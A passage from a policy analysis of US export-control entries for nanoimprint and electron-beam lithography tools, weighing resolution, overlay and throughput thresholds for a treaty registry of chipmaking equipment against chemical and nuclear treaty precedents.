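The list also covers two supplies that imprint tools need: templates designed for certain controlled chips (3B001.i) and resists designed or optimised for the imprint tools in 3B001.f.2 (3C002.e). A treaty body might find these entries useful, since a fab that wears out a template every 50 wafers has to keep buying or making more. It would learn little from them about Prinano, which makes its own resist.

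For electron beams, 3C002.b covers resists that need no more than 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre, or 1 microcoulomb per cm². In effect, this controls resists by speed, because a resist that needs a hundredth of the charge takes a hundredth of the time to expose. At that dose, the single beam that needed two and a half days per wafer would finish in about 35 minutes, not counting the time to move the wafer. But only about six electrons would land on a contact hole 10 nm wide, and the 40% random variation in that number would ruin the layer. The entry does not cover the much less sensitive resists that a violator would need for critical layers.

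### Two overlay tiers for imprint tools

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, added overlay-based limits in a rule on chipmaking equipment, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The stricter entry, 3B001.f.5, covers imprint lithography equipment with an overlay accuracy "less (better) than 1.5" nm, and the more lenient one, 3B993.f.2, covers imprint tools with overlay "above 1.5 nm and less (better) than or equal to 4.0 nm".

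The agency's reason for the stricter entry, 3B001, is that an imprint tool must have a small overlay error to make "advanced-node" chips, its term for leading-edge logic and memory. It reserved 3B001 for equipment used only for advanced chips or designed specifically for them. It created 3B993 for equipment that helps make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses in older processes, and concluded that such equipment did not justify a countrywide licence requirement or a presumption that the government would refuse the licence. The same rule moved the less accurate immersion scanners into 3B993 because fabs also use them for older chips.

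The agency does not explain why it chose limits of 1.5 and 4.0 nm. The 1.5 nm limit matches the stricter limit for immersion scanners, but 4.0 nm is much looser than the more lenient limit for those scanners, which is 2.4 nm. Canon's published specification for its tool is 4 nm or less, so the agency may have extended the imprint tier to include that tool, although it names no manufacturer in its explanation of the two entries.

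All of Canon's published overlay figures for the FPA-1200NZ2C, from the 4 nm specification to the 2.1 nm single-machine result, put the tool in the lenient tier. Canon would have to cut the single-machine figure by more than a quarter to reach the stricter tier.

The wording does not make clear which of these figures counts. For scanners, the list specifies single-machine overlay ("dedicated chuck overlay"). The imprint entries have no such definition and do not mention standard deviations. Canon's figures differ by almost 2 nm depending on the measurement, which is most of the width of the tier. A maker could rate a tool at 4.1 nm against a scanner's layers and argue that it belonged in neither tier, even if the tool achieved 2.5 nm against its own layers.

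The drafting also contains smaller errors. The stricter entry had no unit after "1.5" in the December 2024 text and still had none in August 2026. The imprint tiers omit a tool with an overlay of exactly 1.5 nm, because one covers values below 1.5 nm and the other covers values above it. The scanner tiers avoid this gap by including 1.50 nm in the stricter tier. An older scanner entry, 3B991.b.2.f.3, covers machines whose machine-to-machine overlay is "no better than" 0.3 micrometres, which on a literal reading controls the worse machines and exempts the better ones. Exporters can usually guess what the drafters meant, but a state that wanted to keep a machine off a treaty register would read the text literally.

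### What the tiers change for Canon

An American company needs a licence to export to China any imprint tool covered by the 45 nm entry, whatever the tool's overlay. The overlay tiers matter mainly for machines made outside the United States. The United States claims authority over such machines under its foreign direct product rules if they depend on American technology, software or tools, or contain a component made with them.

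For imprint tools, the overlay tiers determine how far the American rule reaches. If a foreign-made tool has overlay better than 1.5 nm, the rule can apply to a sale to any buyer in China. If its overlay is between 1.5 and 4.0 nm, the rule applies when the sale involves a company with a Footnote 5 mark on the agency's Entity List, which the agency gives to companies for helping, or being able to help, China make advanced chips. A sale to an unmarked buyer could still require a licence because of how the buyer meant to use the tool.

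A single chip in a foreign machine is a warning sign that the machine falls under the Footnote 5 rule, because the agency presumes that any chip came from a plant with at least one American tool. The American law firm ArentFox Schiff calls this the "Just One IC Rule" in its *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

Even so, Canon's exports from Japan probably depend on Japanese law. The American rules exempt many exports from listed countries whose governments can control the equipment themselves. In April 2026, the American Enterprise Institute described extending the rules to allied-made lithography tools as a last resort that Washington had not yet used. As a Wassenaar member, Japan should have the 45 nm entry on its own list, so resolution alone would require Canon to get a licence for China.

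The table applies the American entries to the machines from the earlier sections, using their makers' published figures.

| Tool | Entry based on resolution or beam | Overlay tier for imprint tools |
|---|---|---|
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C | 3B001.f.2 | Lenient (4 nm specified) |
| Prinano PL-SR | 3B001.f.2 | Unknown, neither if overlay is 10 nm or worse |
| Prinano PL-AS | 3B001.f.2 | Neither (about 100 nm) |
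| SET NPS300 | 3B001.f.2 | Neither (250 nm) |
| Mapper FLX-1200 | 3B001.f.4, through overlay | Does not apply |
| Multibeam MBX | 3B001.f.4, through overlay | Does not apply |
| Xizhi | 3B001.f.4, probably through beam size | Does not apply |
| IMS mask writer | 3B001.f.3 | Does not apply |

Unlike the 45 nm entry, the overlay tiers distinguish Canon's stepper from the full-wafer presses. No equivalent tier distinguishes electron-beam writers from one another.

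### Limits on speed that already exist

Regulators sometimes dismiss speed as too dependent on operating conditions to write into law, yet the American list limits speed in several places.

| Entry | Equipment | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.4 | Etchers for deep vertical holes through silicon | More than 7 micrometres per minute |
| 3B991.b.1.c.1 | Rapid annealing equipment | More than 0.005 m² of wafer per minute |
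| 3B991.b.3.c | Machines that seal ceramic chip packages | One package per minute or more |
| 3B991.b.1.j.3 | Electron-beam systems | More than 3 million digital-to-analogue conversions per second |
| 3B993.f.3 | Parts that speed up certain scanners | More than 1% more wafers per hour |

The etching entry comes with the clearest explanation. It covers tools that etch the holes used to connect stacked memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that a high etch rate and an even depth across the wafer matter because high-volume manufacturing depends on throughput and yield. The entry therefore sets a minimum etch rate and also requires that the depth vary by no more than 2% within a wafer and that the hole be at least ten times as deep as it is wide. A machine that etches quickly but unevenly falls outside the entry. Earlier sections similarly found that a patterning tool's speed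 means little without overlay and defect figures from the same wafers.

The annealing limit of 0.005 m² per minute comes closest to a throughput threshold for a patterning tool. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 0.0707 m², so the limit equals about 4.2 wafers per hour. By coincidence, that is close to the 3.4 passes per hour that the training run of 10^26 operations requires. Measuring area also allows tools that use different wafer sizes to be compared. SecureFoundry's electron-beam writer, for example, patterned a 100 mm wafer in 15 minutes. That is only 0.0005 m² per minute, a tenth of the annealing limit, although its rate of four wafers per hour would appear to exceed 3.4.

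The export-control speed threshold for electron-beam systems dates from an era of slower electronics. It applies to the conversion rate, which measures how fast a machine can steer its beam. JEOL's scan engine makes 125 million steps per second, about forty times the threshold, yet still takes days to write a fine pattern across a wafer. On most layers, the charge the beam carries limits writing speed, and the conversion rate does not measure that. The threshold therefore has to apply to the rate at which a tool finishes wafer area. Otherwise a maker can exceed it without getting any closer to production, or stay below it by adding beams.

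The scanner entry is the only one based on wafers per hour. It covers anything made or adapted to "increase the number of wafers processed per hour, averaged over any time interval", by more than 1%. Because the interval can be any length, the entry seems to cover parts that shorten repairs as well as parts that speed up each exposure. The agency added matching controls on software and technical know-how, and said the software control was meant to close a possible workaround.

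A 1% increase in throughput is tiny for a commercial fab but significant by treaty standards. On the Nikon immersion scanner, rated at 280 wafers per hour, it adds 2.8 passes per hour, four times what Mapper's machine achieved. At 70% uptime, that is about 17,000 extra passes a year. The training run needs 20,600 critical-layer passes from a tool that can print each layer in one pass.

The entry covers only parts for optical scanners. The clearest counterpart among non-optical tools is Canon's cluster, whose throughput doubles when the owner expands it from two printing stations to four. The list might still cover the extra stations as components "specially designed" for an imprint tool, but that decision would not depend on how much they increase throughput.

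Another entry, 3B994, uses a machine's design as a rough substitute for its speed. It covers certain ion implanters and measuring instruments, but only those designed for volume production. The list's examples are machines that accept the standard sealed carriers in which fabs move wafers, or that connect to an automated wafer-handling system. A similar test for electron-beam writers would exclude most laboratory machines that staff load by hand, and an inspector could apply it by looking at the machine. It would also be easy to evade, because at 3.4 passes per hour a wafer leaves the tool about every 18 minutes, which is slow enough for a violator to have technicians load each wafer by hand.

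### Changes since 2024 and the case for capability-based controls

The limits have changed several times under pressure from buyers. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed in January 2023 to restrict lithography tools above certain performance levels. Japan then widened its controls on equipment related to immersion lithography. The Netherlands began to require licences for advanced immersion scanners, but did not expand its controls on these scanners and on measuring and inspection tools until September 2024. The institute says the delay gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile machines. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion-scanner sales in 2024.

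In January 2025 the United States issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which amended and clarified its December 2024 rule. By August 2026 the American list had two entries that were not in the December text, 3B001.f.6 and 3B993.f.4. Both cover add-ons for immersion scanners that improve resolution and overlay together. The first applies to add-ons that bring overlay to 1.5 nm or better, and the second to those that bring it to between 1.5 and 2.4 nm. Entry 3B993 now also covers specially designed components and accessories, which it originally did not.

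These additions respond to a weakness in any threshold that applies to a machine on the day of sale: an owner can buy a machine below the limit and improve it later. The institute says this has happened in China, where chipmakers bought immersion scanners legally and then upgraded them. It gives the example of SMIC, which tested a scanner designed for 28 nm chips for use on 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips. Imprint tools could present a similar problem, given how much Canon has improved their overlay.

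*The Lithography Loophole*, the institute's paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres, proposes three remedies: controls based on what a machine can measurably do, a presumption that the government will refuse licences for advanced lithography systems throughout China, and limits on servicing machines already there. The first is the most relevant to a registry. The paper argues that current controls depend too much on the chip generation a buyer says it will make, and that regulators should instead use measurable engineering parameters: aperture, overlay, wavelength and whether the machine uses immersion. Exporters would then not have to guess a buyer's intentions, the agency would have fewer cases to judge one by one, and Congress could follow the method already used for AI chips, which sets limits on computing performance.

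The paper considers the objection that China could buy the restricted parts separately through other countries and assemble the machines at home. It concedes the risk and recommends extending the controls to vital components. It still recommends controlling whole machines first, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder and slower than buying a complete one.

Their criticism applies only partly to the American list. Its scanner entries already use resolution and overlay, and only the licence requirements for the lenient tier depend heavily on the buyer. The proposal would mostly remove that dependence, but it leaves out throughput, although the institute's estimate of what Chinese fabs could produce is based on scanners that print 275 to 330 wafers per hour.

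The proposal is less useful for non-optical tools. Aperture, wavelength and immersion matter only for machines that project an image with light, so overlay is the one criterion left. Ranking tools by overlay alone would place a slow laboratory writer with good alignment above a fast one with poor alignment.

Congress has considered a broader approach. A bipartisan group of fifteen members introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would ban selling the most critical chipmaking tools, including immersion scanners, to China and servicing them there. It would give diplomats a set period to persuade allies before the United States acted alone. In April 2026, the institute described the bill as under consideration. The control list of 12 August still put immersion scanners in two overlay tiers, with the lenient one under the separate, buyer-based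 rules, so the bill had not changed those entries by then.

### How a licence differs from a registration

American licence rules cover exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a change of end use or end user. If an exporter ships a tool to a warehouse and the buyer later installs it in the fab named at the time of export, the move from warehouse to fab is not a transfer and needs no licence. A registry would have to record that move, because inspectors need to know which building the tool is in and when it starts printing.

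New licence rules usually exempt machines that owners already have. The December 2024 rule also exempted some shipments that were already on their way on 6 January 2025, if they arrived by 3 February. These exemptions are reasonable in trade law, but they reward early buying, as the Dutch delay did. A registration duty could apply to every existing machine from the first day. Early buyers would keep their machines, but the treaty body would know about the machines, so buying before the deadline would bring no advantage.

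Licences also work poorly when the maker and the buyer are in the same country. In principle, the American rules could apply to Prinano's sale of a PL-SR to a Chinese chipmaker. The tool falls under the 45 nm entry, it probably contains at least one chip made with American equipment, and the rules cover transfers within China if a party to the sale has a Footnote 5 designation. Prinano has not named its customer, so outsiders cannot tell whether that last condition is met, and the United States has no inspectors in Hangzhou to check. A treaty that China had joined could require the maker and the owner to declare the tool and give inspectors the right to see it.

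Export controls treat countries differently by design. The stricter overlay tier applies to Macau and a group of countries that includes China, because the American government's stated aim is to limit China's military modernisation. The Canon machine at the Texas Institute for Electronics raises no export question while it stays in the United States, but a treaty register would have to list it on the same terms as one in Shanghai.

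Passing the limit also has milder consequences under a registry than under export controls. An export limit that covers harmless machines can make exporters lose sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security created its lenient tier partly to avoid that. Owners who must register a machine only file a declaration and accept occasional inspections. A registry can therefore set lower limits than an export list, as long as inspectors can keep up with the number of machines.

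Export controls and a treaty both depend on honest measurement, and export law relies heavily on the exporter for it. Makers classify their own machines, and the imprint entries do not specify a test pattern, a number of wafers or a reference layer for overlay, so two engineers could measure the same tool and put it in different tiers. Exporters risk a penalty for misclassifying a tool, which encourages caution in countries that enforce the law. A state hiding a production line has no such incentive, so a treaty would have to specify the test and let inspectors repeat it.

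One part of the December 2024 rule resembles a register. Exporters may send high-bandwidth memory to certain packaging sites without a licence if they keep count of it. When the packaging site sends finished accelerators back, the exporter must check that they contain as many units of memory as it shipped. A gap of more than 1% counts as a warning sign, and the exporter cannot send more memory to that site or customer until it resolves the gap. If it cannot, it must report the dates, quantities, customer, site and intended use to the government within 60 days of finding the gap. The agency expected about ten such reports a year. A tool registry could compare makers' delivery records with owners' declarations in the same way. Because Canon hoped to sell only 10 to 20 imprint tools a year, even one missing machine would be easy to notice.

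## Should a registry go by resolution, overlay or throughput

A treaty could choose which imprint and electron-beam tools to register by their resolution, overlay or throughput, or it could register all of them regardless of performance. A registry has to work on the day of sale, as an export rule does, and also years later, after the owner has tuned the machine or added to it.

American export law already controls chipmaking tools by resolution and overlay, and the American Enterprise Institute wants more controls based on measurable performance. The draft treaty would register nearly everything because its definition of chipmaking equipment sets no performance limit. We found no published proposal for a throughput rule or a limit per site, so the arguments for them below rest on calculations from published figures. Wasil and colleagues come close to a throughput rule when they suggest estimating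 a site's output from its lithography machines.

### Resolution

The best argument for resolution is that the owner of an electron-beam writer cannot easily hide the machine's resolution. An inspector can ask for a test pattern and examine it under a microscope. The result depends on the electron source, the lenses and the voltage, not on how much the machine has been used recently. An owner who spoiled the focus for the test would have to explain why the machine was bought if it performed so poorly. A resolution limit also catches promising tools early. Canon's nanoimprint tool was printing 30 nm lines by 2017, when its overlay was still too coarse for DRAM.

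Resolution is a weaker criterion for imprint tools, because the template sets the line width. An owner could fit a press with a coarse template, which prints coarse lines, and show inspectors only that one. A resolution rule for imprint would have to rely on the maker's specification or on the finest template anyone has used in that model.

The main objection, which the laboratory writers raised at the outset, is that resolution has little to do with output. Under a 45 nm limit, as in American export law, inspectors would spend most of their visits at universities.

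Regulators have already had to abandon one limit based on feature size. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to define advanced DRAM as memory with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. Chipmakers could make memory far denser without crossing that line by redesigning the memory cell or stacking cells in layers. In December 2024 the agency replaced the limit with two others, a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Both apply to the finished memory, so chipmakers gain no advantage by reaching the same density another way.

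### Overlay

A state with slow tools can compensate by buying more of them or starting earlier, but neither would make tools that misplace layers by 15 nm useful for 7 nm logic. Overlay therefore comes closest to showing whether a tool can make an accelerator's critical layers at all. It also separates Canon's stepper from presses that align only to within 100 nm or more.

Overlay depends on the whole process as much as on the tool, which is one reason Canon's published figures for a single model range from 2.1 to 4 nm. The December 2024 rule restricts certain machines that measure a wafer's shape before exposure, because fabs feed the measurements to the scanner to improve its overlay. The Bureau of Industry and Security also restricts some instruments that check overlay after the resist is developed and send corrections back. An unmodified patterning tool could therefore cross an overlay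 limit because its owner bought a measuring machine.

An owner could also make overlay worse on purpose, for example by leaving off some of the distortion corrections in Canon's tool during an inspection. The wafer would look as if a mediocre machine had printed it, and an inspector would have to know the tool well to notice.

An overlay limit set for complete patterns would also miss machines that make only part of a pattern. Cuts in 20 nm lines can tolerate an error of up to about 10 nm, so a cutting tool could help a chipmaker that has immersion scanners even if its overlay error were well above a 4 nm limit. An overlay rule also doesn't account for production volume.

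### Throughput

Of these measures, only throughput rises in proportion to the number of accelerators a tool could make. It also separates today's machines most widely. A laboratory writer with a high beam current makes about 0.03 passes per hour, while one Canon printing station makes about 20, more than 600 times as many. Only a few wafer writers, such as Mapper's, SecureFoundry's and Multibeam's, fall in between, so a treaty could put its limit almost anywhere in that gap without changing how it treats university writers or Canon's tool. Overlay leaves much less room for a limit, because the published figures for laboratory writers, 12 to 15 nm, are only three or four times Canon's specification.

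A throughput test would also reveal little about the owner's business. Inspectors would need a reference pattern, a stated dose and a clock, but not the owner's chip designs, which an overlay test on product wafers might expose.

Throughput is a difficult basis for a registry because the term has several meanings, an owner can understate a tool's throughput or raise it later, and many slow tools together can do the work of a fast one.

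### Peak, sustained and good-wafer throughput

SEMI, the industry association that writes standards for chipmaking equipment, first published its E10 standard in 1986. E10 divides a machine's time into six states: productive, standby, engineering, scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and time when the factory does not plan to operate it. A companion standard, E79, covers productivity, including throughput and overall equipment efficiency (OEE). OEE is usually the share of total time that the machine is available, multiplied by its speed as a share of the theoretical rate and by the share of its output that is good.

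The resulting figures can differ widely for a single imprint station. The first number below comes from Koch and Patel's cycle time for Canon's tool, and the other factors are assumptions.

| Measure | Calculation | Passes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 143 seconds per wafer | 25 |
| Sustained | 70% availability, 80% of theoretical speed | 14 |
| Good-wafer | half of all passes need rework | 7 |

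The station's OEE is 28%, and its owner could honestly quote any of the three figures. All three exceed the 3.4 passes per hour that one large training run requires, so the choice makes no difference for Canon's tool. It does matter for a slower tool. With the same factors, a tool that peaks at 5 passes per hour produces only 1.4 good passes per hour, which is below the requirement.

Good-wafer throughput best predicts the number of accelerators, but it is a poor legal measure because the owner controls nearly everything in it. A violator could lower the result by feeding warped wafers into the machine during the test. Sustained throughput also depends on how much the owner runs the machine. Because overall equipment effectiveness (OEE) counts total time, a tool that stood idle for eleven months would score very low, though it could start work the next day.

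A violator could evade the registry more subtly by logging a year of chipmaking as engineering time. INFICON, which sells instruments and software to fabs, quotes E10's definition of the engineering state in *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?*. It covers time when a working tool "is operated to conduct engineering experiments", especially when that use is not typical of production. With a new process, the engineering label would be partly true. For its own tracking, INFICON uses both uptime, which includes productive, standby and engineering time, and manufacturing time, which leaves engineering out. A registry that had to use one of them should use uptime.

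Peak throughput is safer than either because idle time and bookkeeping cannot lower it. It is the rate the machine reaches on good test wafers when nothing goes wrong. In the example above, it overstates real output by a factor of three or four. That error is acceptable for a rule that requires only a declaration, since owners would just declare a few machines too many. The American limit on scanner add-ons is similarly broad, since a part that speeds up only the machine's best hour can qualify.

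An owner could still slow a machine before the test by lowering its beam current, giving the resist longer to fill the template or having the maker lock some of its columns in software. The Bureau of Industry and Security has faced a similar problem. It gives a software key that lets someone use a controlled machine the same classification as that machine's software, and it has separate policies for keys that turn on dormant functions and so move a product from an uncontrolled to a controlled state. A treaty test would have to rate each machine with all its installed hardware working, including anything that software had disabled.

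Timing a full wafer is impractical on a slow writer that takes two and a half days to pattern one. Inspectors could time a strip covering 1% of the pattern, which would take about 36 minutes, and scale the result up. They would have to time wafer loading and alignment separately and add those times once.

After the test, the machine's own records could show whether its use had changed. SEMI's E116 standard defines the data a tool needs to track its state and report it to the factory's computers without operator input. SEMI has also added reliability measures based on work done, such as the number of laser pulses in an exposure tool. For an electron-beam writer, the natural measure is the electric charge delivered. On the 30% pattern at 100 microcoulombs per cm², the training run's 20,600 passes need about 440 coulombs, however many machines share the work. A single 100-nanoampere writer running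 70% of the year delivers 2.2 coulombs. For imprint tools, the measure would be template presses, and the same run would need about two million.

Readings from a sealed counter of this kind would be hard to explain away, but the registry would have to allow for sparse patterns. Layers of cuts that cover 3% of the wafer need only a tenth of the charge, so a low reading would not prove that the machine had not been used for work of interest to the registry.

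### Raising a tool's speed after registration

For an electron-beam writer, passes per hour equal

3,600 ÷ (D × A / I + h)

where D is the dose, A the exposed area, I the total beam current and h the seconds spent loading and aligning each wafer. The reference pattern fixes D and A, but the owner can change I and h. Liu and colleagues' 88-column design makes 0.37 passes per hour on the 30% pattern. If better electron sources tripled the current in each column, the same machine would make about 1.1 and cross a limit of one pass per hour. From the outside it would look no different.

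Modular tools are easier to enlarge. If one chamber of Multibeam's MBX makes 1.2 passes per hour, within the range the company advertises, three chambers make 3.6, which is enough for the training run. Adding two stations to Canon's two-station cluster likewise doubles its speed. An owner might also declare each chamber as a separate tool so that each falls below the limit. The registry's rules therefore have to define one machine, for instance as everything that shares a wafer-loading system.

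American export law offers a model for keeping a registry current. In the December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security created a licence exception for shipments of older equipment to certain Chinese fabs that do not make advanced chips. The exporter must give notice 45 days before shipping, report each installation within 30 days and confirm every year that the fab is not using the equipment for advanced chips. If the exporter learns that the use has changed, it must report this within one business day. A registry could ask owners for similar reports before any change that raises a tool's test speed by more than a set percentage.

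Service engineers are another source of information. Under the same rule, a customer's request for maintenance on a machine that a third party has altered for more advanced work is a warning sign. A treaty could require the maker to report the alteration. This would help little with machines that their owners build and service themselves.

### Many slow tools

A state could avoid a per-tool limit by splitting the work among machines that each fall below it. A laboratory writer that takes two and a half days per pass would need 51,500 days for the training run's 20,600 passes. That is about 140 tool-years, or about 200 writers each running 70% of the time for a year. The table gives the number of machines needed if each runs just below a given limit.

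| Limit per tool, passes per hour | Tools needed for the training run |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 34 |
| 0.017 (one pass in two and a half days) | about 200 |

A limit near the required total of 3.4 passes per hour is almost useless, because a state could reach that total with two machines just below the limit. A limit of 0.1 passes per hour is more useful, because a state would need about 34 unusual machines and would struggle to buy that many from a handful of makers without anyone noticing. The programme with 200 laboratory writers looks least likely, because the writers would fill about 5,400 m² if each took up the 27 m² that Multibeam's single-chamber system needs.

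The 200 writers would not have to match one another, however. Twenty passes on a wafer take 50 days of beam time, so each writer could write every critical layer on its own wafers and finish about five wafers a year. Each wafer would still have to go back to a fab for etching and deposition after every pass. If the writers were scattered among universities, that would mean about 20,600 wafer trips, which inspectors might detect more easily than the writers. The writers' overlay is also too coarse for the critical layers.

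The Bureau of Industry and Security faced the same kind of evasion with memory chips. It limited high-bandwidth memory by bandwidth per square millimetre instead of bandwidth alone, so that accelerator designers could not escape the control by using more, smaller chips. No such ratio would work for patterning tools, because density is not a useful measure for slow machines. A treaty would have to add up their throughput.

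### A limit per site

The simplest way to total throughput is by site. If the rule applied once all the patterning tools at one address could together make 0.5 passes per hour, a university with two laboratory writers, at 0.03, would have nothing to declare. A building with 30 of those writers would reach the limit, as would a single machine like Mapper's.

The registry then needs a definition of "site" that an owner cannot evade by putting up a partition wall. Under the December 2024 rule, each building normally counts as a separate facility. But the Bureau of Industry and Security treats two buildings as one if one of them makes advanced chips and they are connected in a way that lets production run across both. The exporter, which has the relevant information, can rebut this by showing that the other building makes no such chips.

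Industry definitions would help less here. SEMI's E124 guide covers how to measure the productivity of an integrated production line. It lets a factory assess lines separately if they share no equipment or wafer-handling system, and it excludes lines whose wafers leave and come back. Both provisions make sense for comparing factories, but a violator could use them to split a programme on paper. The training run's 1,030 wafers would fit in 42 standard carriers of 25, so a van could move them between buildings.

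A limit on each country's total would remove the incentive to scatter machines, but inspectors cannot add up undeclared tools. The limit works only if owners also report their small machines or makers report every sale.

### Registering every tool of a type

If a registry listed every imprint and electron-beam tool, inspectors would have the data for any calculation they wanted, and owners would gain nothing by understating a machine's performance. Any unlisted tool would also be a violation in itself. Under a performance rule, inspectors who found a hidden machine would first have to show that it exceeded the limit, and the owner might remove parts from it in the meantime.

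Nuclear safeguards similarly require states to declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, including what they use for energy, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Tool owners would have a lighter burden, since an electron-beam writer used for research might need only one form a year.

It is hard to decide which tools belong to the type. Laboratories often turn a scanning electron microscope into a pattern writer by adding a beam blanker and a pattern generator. American regulators have already had to make a similar distinction, and their control list exempts general-purpose scanning electron microscopes from two of its inspection entries unless the makers designed and equipped them for automatic pattern inspection. A treaty without such an exemption would cover thousands of microscopes, but a treaty with one would miss any microscope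 that its owner converted later.

A list of tool types also goes out of date. Some developers want to print with X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light, or with beams of neutral atoms. Lawyers could argue over whether an X-ray scanner is "non-optical", because X-rays are a form of light. Atoms without an electric charge cannot be steered like electrons, so one approach sends a broad beam of them through a mask full of tiny holes, which is neither direct writing nor imprint.

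The main scanner entry on the American list applies to "photo-optical or X-ray methods" and covers any such machine with a source wavelength below 193 nm, whatever its resolution or overlay. The direct-writing entry requires a focused electron beam. A catch-all entry for projection equipment lists electron beams, ion beams and X-rays. None of these entries lists neutral atoms.

A rule written as "any machine that patterns a wafer at one pass per hour or more" would cover both nanoimprint and electron-beam tools, as would a resolution or overlay limit that named no technology. But a throughput limit without a minimum accuracy would be much too broad, because it would also list the cheap optical machines that print coarse patterns for sensors and power devices, and probably full-wafer presses such as the PL-AS.

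### Quantity thresholds in chemical and nuclear treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets a lower threshold for declaring a plant than for inspecting it, so the treaty body learns about many more plants than it visits. Owners must declare a plant that handles more than one tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, which could serve as weapons or ingredients for them but have some commercial use, and routine inspections begin above ten tonnes. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes.

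The convention also defines capacity by peak rather than sustained throughput. A plant's production capacity is its nameplate capacity, which is its output under conditions optimised for maximum quantity, as shown by one or more test runs. If no nameplate figure exists, the designers' calculated output counts instead. A plant that runs at a tenth of its capacity must report the full figure along with what it actually made.

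Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest rule, a state may keep one small facility to make Schedule 1 agents, the most dangerous group, for purposes such as testing protective equipment. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres may not hold more than 500 litres in total. A tool registry could likewise set one limit per machine and another per site, and leave machines below a set capacity out of the count.

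Nuclear safeguards goals are based on quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a first bomb. The equivalent for chips would be the 1,030 wafers of a training run. The agency's standard safeguards agreement also limits how often inspectors may visit small facilities, based on their stock of nuclear material or annual throughput, whichever is greater, so an owner cannot escape scrutiny by keeping stocks low while a lot of material passes through.

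*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of 24 IAEA tools would suit AI. In one of them, each facility submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, and the agency checks the lists against its own measurements to detect losses. Krawec proposes a similar inventory of data-centre hardware but rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand reports. A register of patterning tools would face the same obstacle until a treaty existed.

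Two of the other measures would be easier to start. Under the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme, states can report transactions below the mandatory thresholds, and can report more than once a year. Owners of slow writers could do the same, which would give inspectors some idea of how many machines fall below the limit and who owns them. The agency also has a database that searches public sources for nuclear news twice a day, and Krawec thinks independent researchers could build one for AI without any government's consent. A similar database for patterning tools would have picked up the announcements of the PL-SR and Xizhi, but would not have supplied their missing throughput and overlay figures.

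None of these thresholds helped with sites that states did not declare. The IAEA's earlier safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite regular inspections of its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre. Its scientists worked on enrichment elsewhere on the site and at other locations.

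Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as slow and costly. Each machine produced very little, so Iraq planned to run dozens. Foreign governments had not expected anyone to revive the method. A treaty body could make the same mistake if it dismissed electron-beam writers because they are slow.

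The failure led states to strengthen the system. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, they declare some non-nuclear buildings next to nuclear ones, and inspectors can visit suspicious places with much less political difficulty. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version of the safeguards, and notes that other states' secret programmes under the weaker version all ended or were discovered before producing a weapon. This record is encouraging, but it depends on tips from intelligence agencies, and a hidden chip line would give off no radiation to help them find it.

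The chemical treaty has had similar trouble. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration for years. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. A right to inspect undeclared fabs would achieve little if governments were equally reluctant to use it.

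### The tool cases under each rule

The table below applies a 45 nm resolution limit, a 4 nm overlay limit, a throughput limit of one pass per hour per tool, and a rule that lists every imprint and electron-beam tool. The resolution and overlay limits come from American export law, and the throughput limit corresponds to about 9,700 H100s a year. A tool belongs on the list if a few machines like it could plausibly help supply the training run, whether by printing whole critical layers, a few of them, or only cuts.

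Two rows are hypothetical. In one, 200 laboratory writers have improved their overlay to 4 nm and share a single programme. In the other, an X-ray or atom-beam tool meets all three limits. The Multibeam row is uncertain because the machine's usefulness depends on whether it can write fine cuts, and its speed depends on the test pattern.

| Tool | Belongs on the list? | Resolution | Overlay | Throughput | Every tool of the type |
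|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon FPA-1200NZ2C | Yes | Rightly listed | Rightly listed, at the limit by its specification | Rightly listed | Rightly listed |
| Prinano PL-SR | Probably | Rightly listed | Missing data | Missing data | Rightly listed |
| Prinano PL-AS | No | Wrongly listed | Rightly omitted | Missing data, probably wrongly listed | Wrongly listed |
| Mapper FLX-1200 | No | Wrongly listed | Rightly omitted | Rightly omitted | Wrongly listed |
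| Multibeam MBX-300 | Unclear | Listed for isolated lines, omitted for dense ones | Omitted, wrongly if it can write cuts | Missing data on the test pattern | Listed, wrongly if it cannot write cuts |
| Xizhi | No | Wrongly listed | Missing data | Missing data, almost certainly rightly omitted | Wrongly listed |
| 200 laboratory writers with 4 nm overlay | Yes | Rightly listed | Rightly listed | Wrongly omitted, unless the rule adds up a site | Rightly listed |
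| X-ray or atom-beam tool that meets all three limits | Yes | Rightly listed | Rightly listed | Rightly listed | Wrongly omitted |
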